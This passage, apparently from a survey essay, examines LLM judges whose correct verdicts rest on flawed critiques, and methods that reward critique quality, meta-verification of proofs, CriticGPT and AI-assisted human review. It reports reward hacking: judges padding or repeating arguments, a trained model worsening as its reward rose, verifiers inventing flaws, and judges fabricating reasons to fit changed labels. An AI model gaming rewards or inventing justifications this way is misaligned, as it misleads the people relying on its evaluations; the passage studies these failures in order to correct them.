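| Judge | Right verdicts | Flawed share of right verdicts | Share if flawed critiques led to coin flips |
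|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 24.3% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65.0% | 44.24% | 53.9% |

The last column assumes one lucky guess for every unlucky one. It gives only a rough match, but guessing could plausibly explain much of the problem.

The rates also depend on what counts as a flawed critique. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro combine the HelpSteer3 annotators' reasons into one reference critique, then checked whether a judge named the decisive reasons. By that standard, 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had flawed critiques, less than half the rate in the other study.

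Wang and colleagues give two examples. In one, a judge preferred an account of the causes of the French Revolution for its structure and called both accounts factually correct. According to the human critique, the rejected account contained errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. In the other, the task was to comfort a friend who had lost his job. The judge found "I'm so sorry to hear" too somber and chose a breezier message. Wang and colleagues describe this as a right verdict with a nitpicking critique, but according to the human critique, the breezier message dismissed the friend's feelings, so the verdict looks wrong too.

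*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. A user asked for ads of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response. o3 identified that the other response broke the limit and never named the game. o3-mini praised the winner for its emoji and for a heading labelling the ads "Under 100 Characters", without checking their length.

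Training on verdicts alone can make critiques worse. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share hardly changed for an 8-billion-parameter model. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%.

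In mathematics, outcome training tends to make sound reasoning more common, because sound reasoning succeeds much more often. A judge gains less from comparing responses carefully. If a careful comparison matches the human label 80% of the time and choosing the more detailed response matches it 70% of the time, a judge that takes the shortcut loses little reward.

Flawed critiques matter even if developers use only the verdicts, because they show what the judge responds to. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.1% and 74.7%. Of the first judge's correct verdicts, 40.0% came with flawed critiques, compared with 59.0% for the second. A model trained with the first judge kept improving, while one trained with the second got much worse, even as its reward rose. A judge that favors bulleted lists may be accurate on existing responses, but a model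 trained with it can learn to add lists to everything.

A judge's critiques matter more when someone acts on them. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes cases where a clinician and a model judge agreed that a medical chatbot's answer was incomplete but named different omissions. Software that revised the answer using the judge's critique would add details that the clinician considered unnecessary and leave out the one that mattered.

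### Rewarding the critique as well

To reward good critiques, Wang and colleagues compare the judge's main arguments with the human annotator's. If the judge makes *j* main arguments, the human makes *h*, and *m* of them match, the similarity is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{j + h}$$

Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same response. A judge's critique counts as sound if its similarity to the human's is above 0.5. If the human names a single fatal error, a critique that includes that error and one other main argument scores 0.67 and passes, but one that includes it and two others scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

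The team penalized extra arguments because an early version measured only the share of human arguments that the judge also made, and the judge learned to write more and more arguments. Even with the penalty, long training led the judge to repeat the same critique, so the team told the model that measures similarity to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

The team checked the measure against 49 critiques they had labeled by hand. The table shows how often three models agreed with those labels.

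| Model checking the critique | Judging it directly | Comparing main arguments with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

Every model did better when it had a human critique to compare with. The team used GPT-5 mini for training because it was cheaper than Gemini. GPT-5 mini was right on 42 of the 49 critiques, but with so few examples, its true accuracy could be from about 73% to 93%.

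The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\, c & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is 1 for a sound critique and 0 for a flawed one, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. *R-Align* is stricter, giving 1 point if both the verdict and the critique are right and nothing otherwise. Suppose a judge writes four judgments of the same pair. Under GRPO, the three rules give these advantages, with λ = 1:

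| Judgment | Verdict only | Wang and colleagues | *R-Align* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound critique | 0.58 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Right verdict, flawed critique | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Right verdict, flawed critique | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict reinforces flawed critiques that reach the correct verdict as much as sound ones. *R-Align* discourages a correct verdict with a flawed critique as strongly as a wrong verdict.

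Most preference datasets have no human critiques. In the main experiment, only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had them. For the rest, a second model called the *MetaRM* predicts the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique. A right verdict earns 1 point plus the bonus the MetaRM predicts for the critique. The MetaRM learns from the pairs with human critiques and keeps learning throughout training, because the judge's writing changes and a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate.

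| Training of the 7-billion-parameter judge | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 61.6% |
| Verdict and critique | 63.4% |
| The same, but rewarding critiques even when the verdict is wrong | 62.8% |

The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%, so rewarding critiques added 1.9 points rather than 3.2. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, compared with 74.6% for GPT-5 and 70.4% for the best other judge built on the same base model.

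The difference was larger when the judges were used to train other models. A model trained with the new judge won 52.3% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only judge and lost 39.4%, averaged over four model judges. It also wrote shorter responses. The new judge's critiques were more useful as well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro edited code using only a judge's critiques, 87.2% of the programs passed their tests with the new judge's critiques, compared with 82.3% with the verdict-only judge's.

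### When the critique is sound but the verdict misses the label

Wang and colleagues' rule gives no credit to a sound critique if the verdict doesn't match the human label. They justify this by reporting that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques. But that result is partly due to how they measure critique quality. The human critique supports the human label, so a critique that favors the other response will rarely make the same arguments.

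A judge may pair a sound critique with a wrong verdict because it contradicts itself, but such contradictions seem to be rare. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, annotators read critiques from judgments with wrong verdicts and marked which verdict each critique supported. The critique supported the judge's own wrong verdict in 87% of cases and the correct verdict in only 2%. For most of the rest, the annotators couldn't tell. An automated tool found support for the correct verdict in 14% of the same critiques, so automated checks may greatly overstate how often judges contradict themselves.

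Other studies use a language model for this check. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) has GPT-4o check only whether the explanation supports the verdict, not whether the code is correct. The check in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also rejects explanations that are too vague to support any verdict.

Training can create contradictions, however. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a judge rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that didn't follow from them. When Wang and colleagues similarly used only the MetaRM's score on pairs without human critiques, one judge improved slightly, but another's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. Some reward for the verdict therefore seems necessary.

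Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, measure how well a critique supports its verdict without using a human critique. Their method, DeCert, scores the comparison on each criterion from −1 to 1, where positive numbers favor the chosen response. If the critique doesn't settle a criterion, the method assumes the worst value that the critique allows:

$$\text{support} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sum_k \omega_k L_k\Big)$$

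Here *ω*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k* and *L*ₖ is that worst value. For general requests, correctness and instruction following each have a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose the critique establishes that the chosen response is more correct and clearer but less complete, and the critique does not cover instruction following. The support is then ½(1 + 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.30) = 0.45. If the critique had also established a tie on instruction following, the support would be 0.60. The support is 0 if the critique establishes that the chosen response is worse on every criterion.

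DeCert also scores whether the critique's claims are true and whether they cover the important differences. It combines the three scores with a geometric mean, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. It then builds preference pairs for DPO from eight judgments of each pair of responses. If all eight verdicts are right, the better critique is preferred. Training reduced the share of reasons that didn't support their conclusion from 21.5% to 3.3%.

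But a critique can support a verdict without being the reason for it, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't settle which is the case. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed labels attached to summaries and found that judges often made up reasons to fit the new label. The study covered only summaries and did not report confidence intervals.

The harder case is when the judge is consistent and the human label is wrong. Suppose annotators preferred a confident answer, missed its false claim and praised its clarity. Wang and colleagues' rule then gives these rewards:

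| Judge's critique | Judge's choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the false claim | The other answer | 0 |
| Misses the claim and praises the formatting | The confident answer | 1 |
| Misses the claim and praises the clarity | The confident answer | 1 + λ |

The judge gets the most reward by copying the annotators' mistake. Random labeling errors would largely average out over many pairs, but a consistent tendency to favor confident errors would not.

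Wang and colleagues found that rewarding critiques even when the verdict was wrong lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points. Most of the benchmarks also use human labels, so a judge that shared the annotators' blind spots could score well, and the experiments can't rule this out.

DeCert has the same weakness, because a verdict that matches the label always outranks one that doesn't, however good the critiques are. But it discards a pair of responses if all eight verdicts contradict the label, which may remove some mislabeled pairs. GRPO also gets no training signal from such a pair. The risk is greatest when the label is wrong and only some of the verdicts match it.

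### Checking whether the flaws are real

Mathematical proofs offer a way for a critique to correct the label, because a second reader can check whether a flaw exists. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, the verifier's reward depended only on how close its score was to an expert's:

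$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's. The verifier could therefore give a bad proof the right score, invent the flaws it lists, and still earn full reward.

Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses, then trained a *meta-verifier* to ask whether the flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied its grade by the earlier reward. For a proof that deserves 0, the rewards could be:

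| Verifier's score | Flaws it names | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A real, fatal flaw | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | An invented flaw | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | A real, minor flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A sound analysis with a slightly wrong score now earns a higher reward than a correct score with invented flaws. This was impossible under Wang and colleagues' rule, which never rewarded a wrong verdict more than a right one.

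The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in scoring accuracy. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality also supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well on that measure.

The team later used these checks to label new proofs, so that confirmed part-level judgments determined the overall label. The verifier analyzes each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported problem several times. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass a majority of their checks, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a valid problem, the proof gets a 1. The team sends the remaining proofs to experts or leaves them out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with experts' labels.

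The second check matters because false flags accumulate over many readings of a proof, just as they do over many steps. If errors are independent, 20 readings with a 5% chance of a false flag in each would flag 64% of flawless proofs. A meta-verifier that catches nine in ten false flags would cut that share to about 10%, and also requiring two confirmed analyses to flag a proof would lower it to under 1%.

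Shao and colleagues trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's scores as rewards. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US university competition, with extensive checking and revision. The best human score was 90. Essays and advice are harder to judge this way because a second reader may agree that a flaw exists but not that it matters.

### People who judge with a critique in hand

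Critiques can also help people judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that labelers reported more flaws in answers when they saw model-written critiques. These labelers drew about as many flaws from the model's critiques as unassisted labelers found on their own, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. Minor flaws increased the most, but labelers also reported more major and critical ones.

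The labelers also gave the answers lower ratings. They may have been better informed, or a list of complaints may have made them harsher. The ratings alone don't show which.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques on flaws they knew were real. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and trained a model, CriticGPT, to review it. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

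But CriticGPT also reported far more invented bugs and nitpicks than people did. The two problems are different. An invented bug doesn't exist, while a nitpick is real but too minor to matter. Both become more common as critiques get longer, because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to raise a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by choosing among sampled critiques using

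$$\text{reward model score} + b \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

A larger *b* favors critiques that comment on more of the code. They did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

Human reviewers who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, but they also included more invented bugs and nitpicks. CriticGPT's own critiques were about as thorough as those of the assisted reviewers and contained even more invented bugs and nitpicks.

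CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed flaws that CriticGPT invented.

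McAleese and colleagues did not test whether critiques improve the trained models, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They warn that critics could replace some human biases with new, more consistent ones.

### Do critiques improve judgment or only change it?

Critiques can do either, depending on how often they are right and how well people spot the ones that are wrong. If a critique is right with probability *p*, raises accuracy by *g* when it is right and lowers it by *h* when it is wrong, the average change is

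$$p\,g - (1-p)\,h$$

If *g* and *h* are both 20 percentage points, a critic that is right 80% of the time raises accuracy by 12 points, and one that is right 40% of the time lowers it by 4.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses that high-quality raters had already labeled accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of ordinary raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the ordinary raters were right 71.3% of the time. Letting the raters decide those sentences and the fact-checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

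The researchers then tried ten kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Showing the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence made raters rely on it too much. Showing only its search results and quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, raising overall accuracy to 91.3%. But this benefit disappeared as raters gained experience, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

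Two studies from 2026 also found that people don't always catch a model's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people saw a model's suggested answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. When the model was wrong, people adopted its answer more than half the time.

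The results were better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked legal requirements with help from a model that was more accurate than they were. They caught most of the model's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than following the mistakes they missed hurt them.

These later studies show that AI help can improve judgments, not just change them. But they use questions with known answers, and the help often includes a suggested answer as well as reasons. They don't show whether a critique brings someone's choice between two complete responses closer to what that person wants.
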